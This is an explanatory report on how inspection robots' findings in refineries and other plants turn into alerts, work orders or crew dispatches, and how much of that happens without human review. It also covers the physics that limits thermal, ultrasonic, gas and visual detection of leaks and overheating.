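# Autonomy and accountability when inspection robots trigger decisions in industrial plants

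## How does a robot's finding become an action in the plant?

An inspection robot is a legged, wheeled or flying machine that carries sensors around an industrial plant on planned routes, with little or no human steering. Operating companies, which run the plants, send these robots through refineries, substations, factories and offshore platforms to look for overheating, leaks and spills. A finding is what the robot records about one item, such as "bearing at 95 °C" or "liquid on floor". Other software can turn a finding into an instruction to a repair crew or, in principle, into a change in how the plant runs. If this happens before a person has looked at the finding, the response is an action without review. There are usually several programs between the sensor and the response, often from different suppliers.

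### The inspection round

Plant operators have long done inspection rounds by walking a fixed route, often several times a day, and checking the items on a list. Mynavi News' *コスモ石油が製油所に犬型ロボットを導入?* (2026) (roughly, "Is Cosmo Oil bringing dog-shaped robots into its refineries?") describes a trial of how much of that list a four-legged robot can take over. Over five days in May 2026, the robot read pressure gauges, ammeters and level gauges, day and night, in the wastewater area of the Japanese company's Sakai refinery. It also collected data on water channels so that software could look for an oil film. Cosmo next wants to test it on bearing temperatures, pump noise, insulated pipework and gas leaks. The company's head of maintenance strategy told reporters that climbing a ladder to work at height remains a job for people.

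The reason companies most readily give for using inspection robots is that they reduce people's exposure to hazards such as a leaking compressor. The Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC gave this reason for its own robot in Zawya's *ADNOC deploys industry-first heavy-duty robot to strengthen safety, reliability*. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot in the Cosmo trial, adds that manual rounds are error-prone and leave gaps in the data, but it gives no error rate. Robots can also carry sensors that detect things people cannot perceive. At Sakai, an ultrasonic sensor picked up an air leak that operators had missed, though this was a demonstration and doesn't establish a detection rate. Cosmo hopes to find very small hydrogen leaks the same way.

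The usual sensors are these:

- A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and estimates surface temperature from a distance.
- An optical camera, often with a zoom lens, photographs gauges, valves and floors.
- A gas camera works at infrared wavelengths that hydrocarbon vapours absorb, so that an invisible plume shows up in the image like smoke.
- Microphones record the sound of machinery, and ultrasonic ones locate the hiss of gas escaping under pressure.
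- Gas sensors measure the air that reaches the robot. A leak ten metres downwind may never touch them.

Before the first round, an engineer sets a route of waypoints, which are places where the robot stops and records a named item. *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025), a design study for offshore sites, combines such routes with remote control, so an employee on shore can steer the robot for unusual tasks. University teams testing robots for the Brazilian oil company Petrobras also used both modes, according to Estado de Minas' *Robôs quadrúpedes concluem um ano de testes na Petrobras* (2026).

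### A pump with a failing seal

Suppose a refinery pump moves a flammable hydrocarbon liquid. A mechanical seal keeps the liquid in where the rotating shaft enters the pump casing, but the seal is wearing out. At first it leaks a few drips and some vapour, and later it may release a spray that could catch fire. An inspection robot passes the pump every eight hours. If the leak is equally likely to start at any time, the robot's next visit comes four hours later on average, and nearly eight hours later at worst.

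### From the sensor to the crew

On its next visit, the robot stops at the pump's waypoint, takes a thermal image and a photograph, records sound and samples the air. It attaches the time, its position and the pump's equipment number to each recording.

Image analysis then turns the recordings into a finding. It may run on the robot or on a server. In a very simple version, software reads the temperature of the hottest point inside a box that an engineer drew round the seal and compares it with a limit. The analysis can also use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Such a model can handle a question like "is there liquid under this pump?" without special training on that pump. Either way, the result is a short statement, such as "liquid under pump", perhaps with a severity.

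The finding then goes to the fleet software, which schedules the rounds and stores the results. The robot maker ANYbotics says its software files findings under each piece of equipment, tracks changes between visits and can pass problems on as work orders, as reported in Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections*. A work order is an instruction in the maintenance software to inspect or repair a named piece of equipment.

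A program called the decision system has to choose the response to a robot's finding. It may follow fixed rules, such as issuing an urgent work order when there is liquid under a hydrocarbon pump, or it may be an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps through other software. The decision system is easy to overlook because it can be a few rules inside the fleet or maintenance software instead of a separate product.

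*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published account of a whole chain. The team built a four-legged robot that patrols a housing estate for blocked fire passages, standing water and exposed wiring. Their software links each picture to a position, time, waypoint and inspection rule before a vision-language model examines it. The software then puts the model's answer into a fixed form with fields for hazard type, severity, evidence, location and recommended review, and discards answers that do not fit. It stores the original picture and the model's answer, and sends the remaining answers as alerts to a workplace messaging service, where a person reviews them before work-order processing begins.

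Yan and colleagues report 99% success in delivering alarms and generating reports. This figure doesn't measure whether the robot's findings are correct. If the robot mistakes a shadow for a puddle and sends a well-formed alert, that alert still counts as a success, and the check on its form won't catch the mistake.

Offshore's *Yokogawa and ANYbotics partner to advance autonomous inspection robots* describes a design by the automation supplier Yokogawa in which a central server takes in robot data and can connect to control systems, databases of past readings and maintenance software. The server can also send out a robot when a plant instrument raises an alarm. For the leaking pump, a pressure alarm could bring the robot within minutes, well before the next scheduled round. The description comes from Yokogawa, which told Offshore that it had completed several onshore trials with customers.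 The article gives no results from them.

Control over how a finding becomes an action can be split between suppliers. In an article about its work with ANYbotics, the business-software company SAP says that ANYbotics controls how the robot moves and inspects, while SAP controls the work orders, equipment data and priorities that shape what happens to the results. A firm called the integrator connects the robot, AI model and plant software, and its settings can determine whether a finding such as "liquid under pump" is only logged or leads the plant to send a crew.

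### Maintenance software, control system, safety system

A finding can go to very different places. One is maintenance software, which holds each piece of equipment's repair history, the stock of spare parts and the queue of work orders. It works on a scale of hours to weeks, and it changes nothing in the plant until somebody carries out the work. For the pump, it would produce a work order such as "inspect seal, today".

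The control system is the set of computers that keep the process at its target temperatures, pressures and flows. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, describes how this works. A supervisory computer sends target values to controllers around the plant, and each controller reads its sensors and adjusts its valves or motors to stay near the target. A command here takes effect in seconds and could start the spare pump and stop the leaking one.

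The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a preset limit. It might stop the pump and close the valves on either side when a fixed gas detector reaches its limit, regardless of what the robot finds. NIST notes that the safety system is often independent of the control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

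Engineers sort these systems with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's computers and networks in levels by how close they are to the physical process. The table uses the version in joint guidance on AI in industrial plants from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies. The right-hand column applies the model to the pump.

| Level | What belongs there | For the leaking pump |
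|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Pump motor, pressure sensor, valves on either side |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that starts and stops the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, with operator screens | The screen that the control-room operator watches |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, with stored readings | Months of pressure data for the pump |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Repair history and work orders |

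The control system occupies levels 0 to 2, with some site-wide functions at level 3. The agencies' table does not list maintenance software, but as a business system it normally belongs at level 4, though some plants run parts of it at level 3. The table also has no separate level for the safety instrumented system. Based on their function, its sensors and valves belong at level 0 and its logic at level 1. The control system has equipment at the same levels, but the two systems are ideally kept separate.

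The robot does not fit neatly into this scheme. It carries sensors, which belong to level 0, but it communicates by radio with fleet software that may run on a site server or in a supplier's cloud. NIST's example network handles similar equipment, internet-connected sensors, by putting it in a separate segment and routing its traffic through a firewall at the border of the plant network. This way, a robot's finding can reach the maintenance software without passing through the control system.

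Getting a finding to the pump's controller should be harder. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at level 2 or below. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant network pushes data out to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the network. These are only recommendations, however, and an integrator could use a server like Yokogawa's, which links to both control systems and maintenance software, to build a route to either. A product description rarely shows which route a given plant has built, so finding out requires checking the connection's permissions.

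### What "autonomous" covers

A robot can be highly autonomous while people make every decision about the plant. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows for this by dividing a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

1. **Acquiring information:** the robot walks to the pump and records images, sound and gas readings.
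2. **Analysing information:** software, or a person, gets from a dark patch in the photograph to "seal leaking".
3. **Selecting a decision:** someone or something chooses between logging the finding, sending a technician and switching to the spare pump.
4. **Carrying out the action:** the work order goes out, or the motor stops.

Inspection can accurately be called autonomous in plants that automate different stages of this process. In one plant, the robot walks alone and a technician looks through every picture the next morning, so only the first stage is automatic. In another, software flags the leak and drafts a work order that waits for a maintenance planner, which automates the second stage and part of the third. In a third plant, the decision system issues the work order itself.

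Company language tends to blur the line between what the robot does and what people do. The SAP article describes the ANYbotics robot as "fully autonomous" even without a network connection, but also says that "humans remain firmly in the loop". These can both be true if the robot walks and measures on its own and humans are involved in the response, but the article doesn't specify which decisions humans make.

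What the automatic action can affect also matters. Mynavi News reports that Cosmo's robot is to shut itself down if it detects flammable gas or hydrogen sulphide. No person approves that shutdown, so all four stages are automatic, but it affects only the robot, whereas stopping a pump also affects whatever the pump feeds.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier argument that models like this four-stage one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match practice. That is a good reason not to use the four stages to forecast how well a control-room operator will perform, but they are still useful for recording which parts of a job a plant has handed to software.

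### Approval, veto and checking afterwards

Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale for the last two stages. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the machine decides and acts on its own. The three arrangements that matter most for inspection robots are in the middle of the scale.

When approval is required before action, the decision system recommends an action and waits for the planner to accept it. If she is busy when the system reports "liquid under pump, urgent inspection recommended", no one is sent to inspect the leak until she accepts the recommendation.

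With a veto period, the system announces an action and carries it out unless somebody stops it in time. This is level 6 of the scale, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the scale to farm robots, defines it by the limited time a person has to object. A plant might send an urgent work order automatically if nobody objects within fifteen minutes. The order then doesn't have to wait for a busy planner, but nobody can tell from her silence whether she agreed or was away.

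When a person checks only after the system has acted, a mistake may do little harm if the action is a work order that a planner can cancel before the crew sets out. It may do more harm if the action changes the process. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Only approval before action guarantees that a person decides first, and it counts as review only if that person has looked at the finding rather than just clicked through a list. When checking happens afterwards, the plant always acts before anyone has reviewed the finding. With a veto period, whether anyone reviews the finding in time may depend on the hour. If the robot reports the leaking seal at three in the morning and nobody is watching the maintenance queue, the fifteen minutes run out and the order goes to the crew without review.

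## How much is already done without human review?

Software already stores robots' findings and sends alerts about them before anyone has reviewed them, and published accounts describe both practices in at least one named plant. Suppliers also offer software that can issue work orders without review, but they don't name a plant that uses it this way. In the cases below, no robot's finding changes how the process runs.

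The possible responses to a finding can be ranked roughly by how disruptive a mistake would be. The evidence for each response varies in strength. A supplier may only advertise a capability, or it may demonstrate it on stage or in a short trial. An account of regular use at a named plant is stronger evidence, especially when it comes from the company that runs the plant rather than the robot's supplier.

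| Action | For the leaking pump | Strongest evidence that it happens without review |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Store the picture and readings | Regular use at named sites |
| Alert | Message the control room | Named site: Northern Lights, Norway, for dangerous gas levels |
| Create a work order | "Inspect seal, today" | Product documentation, no named site |
| Dispatch a crew | Put the job in a technician's schedule | Advertised for robot findings; documented as a product feature for other triggers |
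| Change a process setting | Reduce the flow through the pump | None in these cases |
| Shut down | Stop the pump and close its valves | None in these cases |

### Storing findings and raising alerts

The fullest public account of a robot at work comes from Northern Lights, a terminal on Norway's west coast that receives liquid carbon dioxide and pipes it to storage under the seabed. The oil company Equinor runs the plant from its Sture terminal in the same municipality and says it operates without staff on site for much of the time. In November 2024 Equinor brought in an ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, and named it Roberta.

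Roberta makes about 180 inspections a day, each a photograph or measurement at a set position. An Equinor software engineer gives this figure in Bailey's *Robotics in Practice*, a trade-magazine article that also credits ANYbotics' chief product officer as its author. Software can file all the results without anyone looking at them first.

The robot can also raise an alert. ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility* says one of the robot's main uses is to warn the operations team about dangerous CO₂ levels. Offshore Technology, which interviewed an Equinor manager, also reports that Roberta sends these warnings. Neither account gives the number of alerts so far or the share that were correct. A person decides what to do after an alert like this, so a false one mainly wastes that person's attention.

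It is less clear how far the robot's software reports other kinds of fault. ANYbotics describes "automatic analysis and anomaly reporting" as part of work still in progress. Offshore Technology implies that Equinor's software already estimates the oil level in a pump's sight glass from Roberta's video, but Bailey's article lists taking pictures of oil-level indicators among the tasks that Equinor planned to add. Real faults at the site are rare, so Roberta's training has included simulated ones.

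Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that AI models process Roberta's data to identify anomalies and determine when a technical team needs to visit, a claim that ANYbotics' own page does not make. Infobae's wording leaves unclear whether software or a person decides when a visit is needed.

The plant's operators now create missions without help from the research team. Equinor's manager also told Offshore Technology that Roberta once tripped and fell into a ditch. People had cordoned off the ditch, but nobody had yet added it to the mission.

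At other named sites, robots reportedly collect data for people or software to analyse. ADNOC's robot, made by Taurob, patrols the Taweelah gas compression plant and helps engineers identify possible gas leaks and hot spots, according to Zawya. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, has completed more than 1,000 autonomous rounds at Equinor sites, according to Cognite, whose software stores the images and sound and checks them for anomalies. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP has used Spot offshore for more than five years to gather data and detect leaks, according to Earl's *The North Sea is full of robots* (2026).

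GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and software, sells image analysis for plants that have far more images than people can check. *Intelligence at Work*, by two of its product managers, Pappas and Joshi, describes an engineer with 4,200 unreviewed images and a winter storm approaching. The software sorts the images in minutes, grades problems on a five-level severity scale and gives her a short list. A level 4 finding produces a recommendation and an alert to the person who needs to act, so a person still decides on the repair. The plant is unnamed, and GE Vernova, the seller, is the only source. The images come from technicians and fixed cameras, and the company describes its use of ANYbotics robots as a partnership in progress.

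By choosing six items for the engineer's list, the software also decides to set aside the thousands of images it didn't flag. If one of those images shows a leaking seal, she gets nothing to approve or reject. So a plant where people approve every action can still leave most of its images unreviewed.

### Issuing work orders

The most precise public description of an automatic work order is in *About Orbit (formerly Scout)*, Boston Dynamics' documentation for its fleet software, Orbit. An inspection raises an alert when, for example, a thermal image shows an object above a preset maximum temperature. Orbit can then send the plant's maintenance software a request for a work order. Either a user triggers the request while looking at the alert, or Orbit sends it automatically as soon as the alert is raised, before anyone has seen the image.

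The function is off by default, and an Orbit administrator has to enable it. The administrator also sets up a template for the work orders. In Boston Dynamics' worked example, an alert about a pipeline leak has a severity of 4, but the template gives the order a default priority of "Medium" instead of taking the priority from the alert. An administrator could easily change this, but the example shows how a single choice during set-up can affect how quickly a crew looks at every later leak.

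Software can also set the limit that triggers an alert. Boston Dynamics' *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections* introduces automatic temperature limits, which Orbit calculates statistically from earlier samples so that plants rely less on experts to set them. If a plant combined these limits with automatic work orders, a crew could receive an order without anyone having set the limit or looked at the image.

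The same announcement offered beta users, who try features before general release, a way to set up automatic work orders with little programming. Boston Dynamics still listed this option as beta on a product page from May 2026. *Boston Dynamics Spot, Stretch and Atlas*, by the workflow software seller Tallyfy, also reports that Orbit's programming interface for work orders is in an "experimental/beta" tier, where a new release may break existing connections. Customers with programmers can instead automate work orders by writing their own program, which Orbit can notify whenever an inspection raises an alert.

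IBM has advertised the same idea in an undated publication, *Mobile robots outfitted with AI extend the workforce*, which says Spot can find a problem and automatically generate a work order in Maximo, IBM's maintenance software. ANYbotics' software can also send findings as work orders to maintenance systems from SAP, Yokogawa and the oilfield-services company SLB. Offshore Engineer doesn't report whether a person has to approve these work orders first.

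None of these sources names a plant that issues work orders from robot findings without review. The feature exists, at least in Orbit, and some customers may well have switched it on. No public evidence shows how many have, or how often the resulting orders are unnecessary.

### Sending a crew

On 13 November 2025, Boston Dynamics and IFS, which sells software for managing equipment and field crews, announced that they were connecting the Spot robot to IFS's AI agents. IFS (2025) says that data from the robot flows into company software, "decisions are made autonomously" and the resulting actions take place in the field. The announcement gives no figures for its safety, efficiency and uptime goals.

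The demonstration at the event was more modest. Brown (2025), in *IFS Shares Industrial X Vision for Industrial Intelligence*, describes a scenario that ran from predicting a maintenance problem through scheduling to repair, with human workers and an AI agent that triaged problems. Spot went to gather more information before a person became involved, which could save a technician a trip. Forrester's *IFS’s Industrial X Unleashed 2025* adds that Spot identified overheating motors. Neither account describes software sending out a crew without anyone's approval.

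Brown saw software dispatching the robot. SAP's work with ANYbotics, described by SAP in March 2026, also has software sending jobs to the robot. A customer can assign a work order to ANYmal as it would to a technician, and the robot carries out the inspection and returns the results to SAP's software. An unnecessary order wastes some robot time, whereas a mistaken crew dispatch takes people away from other repairs and may send them into a hazardous area needlessly.

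Eversource, a New England energy company, was the only prospective user that IFS quoted. Its chief information officer said the integration had "the potential to radically transform our operations". He looked forward to routine robot inspections of substations and to software that would automatically prioritise jobs and dispatch crews. He didn't say that Eversource had bought or tested the joint system.

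No live customer appears to have come forward since. In January 2026, Automation World's *IFS and Boston Dynamics Combine Robotics with Agentic AI* still described the two firms as "working to combine" their technologies. IFS has named customers for IFS Loops, the platform that runs its AI agents. Bulusu, in *IFS Loops*, reports that an agent for restocking parts saved Kodiak Gas Services more than $3 million, but he doesn't mention robots. The figure comes from IFS, which sells the platform. Forrester's account of the New York event puts it at $3 billion, presumably by mistake.

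The technical documentation for IFS Loops is more cautious than the announcement. The agent closest to crew dispatch is the Dispatcher Assistant, which rearranges technicians' schedules when something disrupts them. IFS Loops' *Architecture & capabilities* gives the conditions under which it proceeds automatically:

- The problem is low-risk and has a clear solution within the limits that the customer has configured.
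- The new technician meets all the criteria for the job, and the change causes no conflict.
- The action falls within approved thresholds for autonomous execution.

A dispatcher has to approve the change if its impact is high, if the software assigns low confidence to its recommendation, if there is no suitable time slot, or if someone has to weigh a deadline against the technicians' workload.

The documentation doesn't define "low-risk" or give a value for any threshold. IFS describes the approval steps as configurable, so two companies could run the same product with very different amounts of human approval. An outsider who knows only that a plant uses IFS Loops therefore can't tell whether its crews go out without human review.

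IFS also doesn't present the Dispatcher Assistant as a tool for robot findings. The triggers IFS Loops lists include sick technicians, overrunning jobs, missing parts and severe weather, but not inspection results. IFS Loops' *Digital Worker guides* covers fifteen ready-made agents, and none of their names refers to robots or inspection. A customer could still configure its own agent to handle robot findings, or feed them in as ordinary work orders.

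SAP's *Field Service Dispatcher Agent* describes an SAP agent that proposes a technician, time and place for each job. A human dispatcher verifies every proposal.

However, a dispatcher who approves a crew is mainly checking whether the right technician is going at the right time, not whether the inspection finding is correct. IFS Loops says its software shows the dispatcher ranked options, the reasoning behind them and their effects, but it doesn't mention inspection images. If Orbit automatically created a work order for the suspected pump leak, the dispatcher could approve the crew before anyone had checked whether the dark patch in the photograph was a leak or a shadow.

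### Changing or stopping the process

None of these companies describes a robot's finding automatically changing a temperature, pressure or flow, or shutting down plant equipment. ANYbotics says its software at Northern Lights runs in Equinor's cloud account, within the IT domain, and lists only inspection and alerts as uses. Some plant may have automated process changes or shutdowns without publishing it, but the public claims about "autonomous" action don't establish that any has.

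The nearest thing to a process change is a robot that ADNOC is developing with Taurob, Equinor, Petrobras, TotalEnergies and other partners. Zawya reports that this "operator" robot will be able to lift heavy equipment and turn valves, by remote control or autonomously. ADNOC expects it to be operational by the end of 2026.

Turning a valve can cut off the flow to a pump, so a robot that does it is acting on the process, not just inspecting it. Zawya doesn't report who will decide which valve to turn. If a control-room operator tells the robot to close a particular valve, a person has made the decision, even if the robot walks there and closes it without help. That would not be true if the robot found a leak and software sent the command to close the valve.

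A robot like this could also get round the firewall rules that plants rely on to stop business software from sending commands to the pump's controller, because it could close a hand-operated valve next to the pump instead. To prevent this, the plant would need to restrict what the robot's mission software can order it to do.

Equinor has similar plans under water. Its manager told Offshore Technology that the company's underwater drones do more inspection than physical work but will turn valves in future, as remotely operated vehicles do now.

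Oil companies have a practical reason to want this. Aker BP tested ANYmal X, a version of the ANYmal robot built for explosive atmospheres, on its Valhall platform, 300 kilometres offshore. The company aims to operate complex platforms without people on board by 2027–2029, according to ANYbotics' *ANYmal Closes the Remote Inspection Loop with Aker BP and Cognite* (2023). Someone would have to travel to such a platform to turn any valve that neither the control system nor a robot could operate.

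Researchers are still working on much simpler decisions. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF describes experiments at K-lab, Equinor's test facility, in which robots organise a list of routine tasks among themselves. Open questions include what a robot should do when a photograph of a pressure gauge gives an unclear reading or when a plant alarm goes off.

### How many robots, and what do they trigger?

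Published adoption figures count robots and inspections, and most come from sellers. SAP says more than 200 ANYmal robots are in productive use. ANYbotics told Offshore Engineer that more than 50 customers in power, metals and materials use its system for over 120,000 inspections a month. No customer or independent body confirms either total.

If both figures describe the same robots, each robot averages about 600 inspections a month, or 20 a day. Equinor's engineer reports 180 a day for Roberta. The totals may cover different groups of robots, inspections may be counted differently, or many robots may work much less than Roberta. It is hard to tell how intensively plants use these robots without knowing which explanation is right.

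Robots for the most hazardous areas are only now reaching customers. Offshore Engineer reported in October 2026 that ANYbotics had started delivering ANYmal X to companies including Equinor and DSM-Firmenich. BP, Shell, BASF and others had taken part in hundreds of test missions since 2023. The magazine didn't report which actions the new owners will let the robots' findings trigger.

There is even less evidence about results. Infobae reports that the technology has cut people's exposure to dangerous environments by 70% to 90%, but gives no source for the figure. Equinor projects that broad use of robots and drones could save it more than 1 billion Norwegian kroner (about $99 million) a year. SAP relays a story from ANYbotics about an offshore wind customer that sent nobody to a remote platform for months. When someone did have to go, the customer already knew from the robot's data what was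 wrong, which expert to send and what equipment to bring. SAP doesn't name the customer, and nothing in the story indicates that software decided whom or what to send.

No supplier or customer covered here publishes the share of work orders and crew dispatches that go out before anyone has looked at the finding. A plant could work out part of this for work orders from its own records. Orbit can include the user's identity in a manually created order, so a plant whose template does this could count the automatic orders by counting those with no user attached. A name on the other orders wouldn't prove that the person had looked at the picture.

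## How reliably do the robots detect overheating, leaks and spills?

The published tests covered here measure how well AI models read gauges and judge camera views. None measures how often a patrolling robot notices a hot bearing, a gas leak or a puddle. Physics explains which errors to expect from each sensor, but not how often they happen on a particular route.

A missed fault is a real fault that produces no finding, and a false alarm is a finding where nothing is wrong. The detection rate is the share of real faults that produce a finding. To measure it, a tester has to know about every fault, including any the robot missed. This usually means creating faults on purpose by heating a metal plate, releasing gas at a known rate or pouring water on the floor.

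Companies often publish figures other than detection rates. According to International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*, two Spot robots completed more than 90,000 inspections beneath the production floors of a chip plant in Singapore, with a "mission success rate" of 99%. The companies supplied this figure and the article doesn't define it, but it most likely means that the robots completed their planned rounds. Like the 99% that Yan and colleagues report for delivering alarms, it doesn't measure how many faults the robots found.

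### Overheating

A thermal camera works out temperature from infrared radiation, but surfaces at the same temperature don't all emit the same amount. Emissivity (ε) is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Matt paint and rubber are usually above 0.9, while bare metal can be 0.3 or lower. The lower an opaque surface's emissivity, the more infrared it reflects, so shiny metal also reflects radiation from its surroundings.

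If an engineer leaves the camera's emissivity setting at 1, the temperature it shows is roughly given by

T_app⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_surr⁴

where T_app is the temperature shown, T is the real surface temperature and T_surr is the temperature of the surroundings, all in kelvin. The first term is the radiation that the surface emits and the second is what it reflects. The fourth powers apply to radiation at all wavelengths. Real cameras detect only one band and use their own calibration curve, so this is an approximation.

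Take a bare metal bearing housing at 100 °C (373 K) with an emissivity of 0.3, in surroundings at 20 °C (293 K):

T_app⁴ = 0.3 × 373⁴ + 0.7 × 293⁴ ≈ 1.10 × 10¹⁰

The fourth root is about 324 K, so the camera shows just over 50 °C. If the plant had set an alarm limit of 90 °C, the housing would have to reach about 176 °C to trigger it. At the original temperature, the camera would show 97 °C if the housing had a coat of matt paint (ε = 0.95).

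The camera's software can correct for emissivity if the engineer enters the right value. But she has to know that value, and for shiny metal a small error changes the reading a lot. If she enters 0.4 for the bearing housing instead of 0.3, the corrected reading is about 85 °C, and if she enters 0.2, it is about 126 °C. Putting matt paint or tape of known emissivity on the spot the robot measures is more reliable.

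Comparing each reading with earlier ones, as Orbit's automatic temperature limits do, also helps because the reading for a given bearing is too low on every visit. However, low emissivity reduces the measured change as well as the measured temperature. If the housing warms from 100 °C to 120 °C, the uncorrected reading rises by only about 10 degrees, and a windy day or a lighter load on the machine could hide a rise that small.

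Reflections can also cause false alarms. Suppose a shiny pipe at 20 °C reflects a 150 °C surface nearby. If the hot surface fills the whole reflection, the uncorrected camera shows about 123 °C. The sun can have a similar effect outdoors. A second image from another position can often distinguish a reflection from a real hot spot, because only the reflection shifts when the robot moves.

Robots can also miss faults from a distance, because each pixel averages the radiation from everything inside it. If a loose electrical terminal at 100 °C fills a quarter of a pixel and the rest of the pixel is at 20 °C, the camera shows about 46 °C even with perfect emissivity. Ordinary glass also blocks the wavelengths that most of these cameras use, so a camera pointed at a glass-fronted cabinet measures the temperature of the glass.

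### Leaks that hiss

Pressurized gas becomes turbulent as it escapes through a small hole. The turbulence makes noise across a wide range of frequencies, including ultrasound, which is above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. Most machine noise is lower in frequency, so an ultrasonic microphone can pick out a leak in a hall where a person would hear only the machines.

The robot locates the leak by comparing when the sound reaches each of several microphones. For two microphones a distance d apart, the delay is d sin θ / c, where θ is the angle between the source and straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 10 centimetres apart and a leak 30 degrees to one side, the sound reaches the nearer one about 0.15 milliseconds earlier. Software combines many such delays into a sound map and lays it over the camera image.

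A leak's ultrasonic hiss loses 20 decibels between one metre and ten metres from the source as the sound spreads out. Air also absorbs roughly a decibel per metre at 40 kHz, depending on humidity, which removes about ten more. A leak that is easy to detect beside the pipe can therefore be undetectable from a walkway.

The method also depends on pressure. Escaping air reaches the speed of sound, and becomes loud, when the pressure inside the pipe is about twice the pressure outside. In the trial at Cosmo's Sakai refinery, the robot found a leak in a compressed-air system, and such systems normally run well above that pressure. A low-pressure gas line or a dripping pump seal may leak almost silently, so success with compressed air is little evidence that a robot can detect those faults.

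Air tools, control valves, steam traps and electrical discharges also make ultrasound and can cause false alarms. Hard walls reflect the sound, so the software may place a real leak on the wrong pipe. A crew would then find nothing at the marked spot and might close the work order as a false alarm while the leak continued.

### Gas sensors in wind

A gas sensor's reading depends on the wind as well as on the leak. Downwind of a steady leak, the average concentration is highest along the centre of the plume and falls off to the sides roughly as

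C(y) = C₀ exp(−y² / 2σ²)

where C₀ is the concentration at the centre, y is the distance to the side and σ describes the plume's width. Suppose σ is 0.8 metres at the robot's distance from the leak. A robot two metres off the centre line then measures about 4% of the central concentration, and at three metres it measures less than 0.1%. If the robot is upwind, it may measure nothing.

An inspection robot normally stops at the same waypoints on every round, but the wind shifts, so a stop beside a leaking pump may be inside the gas plume on one round and outside it on the next. Finding no gas at one stop is therefore weak evidence that the pump isn't leaking. Finding none on several sides of the pump would be stronger evidence.

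The sensor also needs time to respond. If it takes 20 seconds to reach 90% of its final reading and the robot walks through a plume in two seconds, the reading will reach only about a fifth of the true concentration, assuming the sensor responds exponentially, as many roughly do. The robot needs to stand still long enough for the reading to settle, and even then gusts can carry the plume away from it.

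Gas detection also depends on the robot's height. Propane and carbon dioxide are denser than air and tend to collect near the floor, where a low four-legged robot is well placed to detect them. Hydrogen and methane usually rise and may pass over the robot.

Some sensors also react to gases they are not meant to measure. For example, many carbon monoxide sensors respond to hydrogen, which can cause a false carbon monoxide alarm, although in a refinery the hydrogen may be just as urgent a problem.

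### Making gas visible

Gas cameras use optical gas imaging, which can detect gas without it touching the robot. The camera's filter passes only a narrow band of infrared, usually around 3.3 micrometres for hydrocarbons. A plume in front of a warm wall absorbs some of the wall's radiation and appears as a dark cloud.

The gas also emits radiation of its own, which can cancel this effect. The contrast between the plume and the background is roughly proportional to

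(1 − e^(−αcL)) × (B_background − B_gas)

where c is the gas concentration, L is the thickness of the plume, α describes how strongly the gas absorbs, and the two B terms are the radiation that perfect emitters would give off at the temperatures of the background and the gas. If those temperatures are equal, the second bracket is zero, and the plume is invisible however much gas it contains. If the gas is warmer than the background, the plume appears bright instead of dark.

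The same gas leak can be easy to see in the afternoon, when the sun has warmed the tank behind it, and invisible at dusk. Wind dilutes the gas and distance shrinks the plume to a few pixels, which makes the leak harder to see. Steam can look like a leak. Software that finds plumes by detecting movement between video frames also has to separate the drifting gas from the robot's own motion, so the robot usually needs to stand still.

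A camera like this cannot detect the tiny hydrogen leaks that Cosmo hopes to find, because hydrogen molecules absorb almost no infrared. Carbon dioxide does absorb infrared, but in a different band, so a plant needs another camera or filter to detect it.

A detection rate for any leak-finding method holds only for the conditions of the test. If a supplier reports that its robot finds 90% of leaks, a buyer should ask how large the leaks were, how far away the robot stood, how strong the wind was and whether anyone had told the robot where to look. A test that released gas at many rates could show how the detection rate changes with leak size, which would be much more useful than a single percentage.

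### Puddles and reflections

A clear liquid on the floor has hardly any colour or shape of its own. A camera can detect it mainly because it darkens a porous floor or reflects its surroundings, and the reflection changes a great deal with the viewing angle. If the robot's camera is 80 centimetres above the floor, water one metre ahead reflects about 4% of the light, and water five metres ahead more than a third. A puddle that can look like a mirror from a distance may therefore look like slightly darker concrete from close up.

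Polished floors also reflect strongly at low angles, so a dry, shiny floor is an obvious source of false alarms. Shadows and old oil stains can look like the dark patch that a puddle leaves. The software may also miss a thin film of liquid on an already dark floor, because there is almost no visible difference to detect.

A second picture from another angle helps here, as it does with hot reflections, because the reflection in a puddle shifts as the robot moves while the puddle's edge stays in place. An earlier photograph of the same floor can rule out stains. Neither check identifies the liquid, and under a hydrocarbon pump it matters a lot whether the puddle is fuel or rainwater.

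Boston Dynamics sells puddle detection as part of AIVI-Learning, the AI image-analysis feature in Orbit. The company says a recent upgrade improved accuracy across visual inspections, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures.

### Reading gauges

Reading gauges is the only part of the robots' job with published scores. Gauge readings can indirectly indicate a leak, for instance when they show that the pressure in a vessel is falling.

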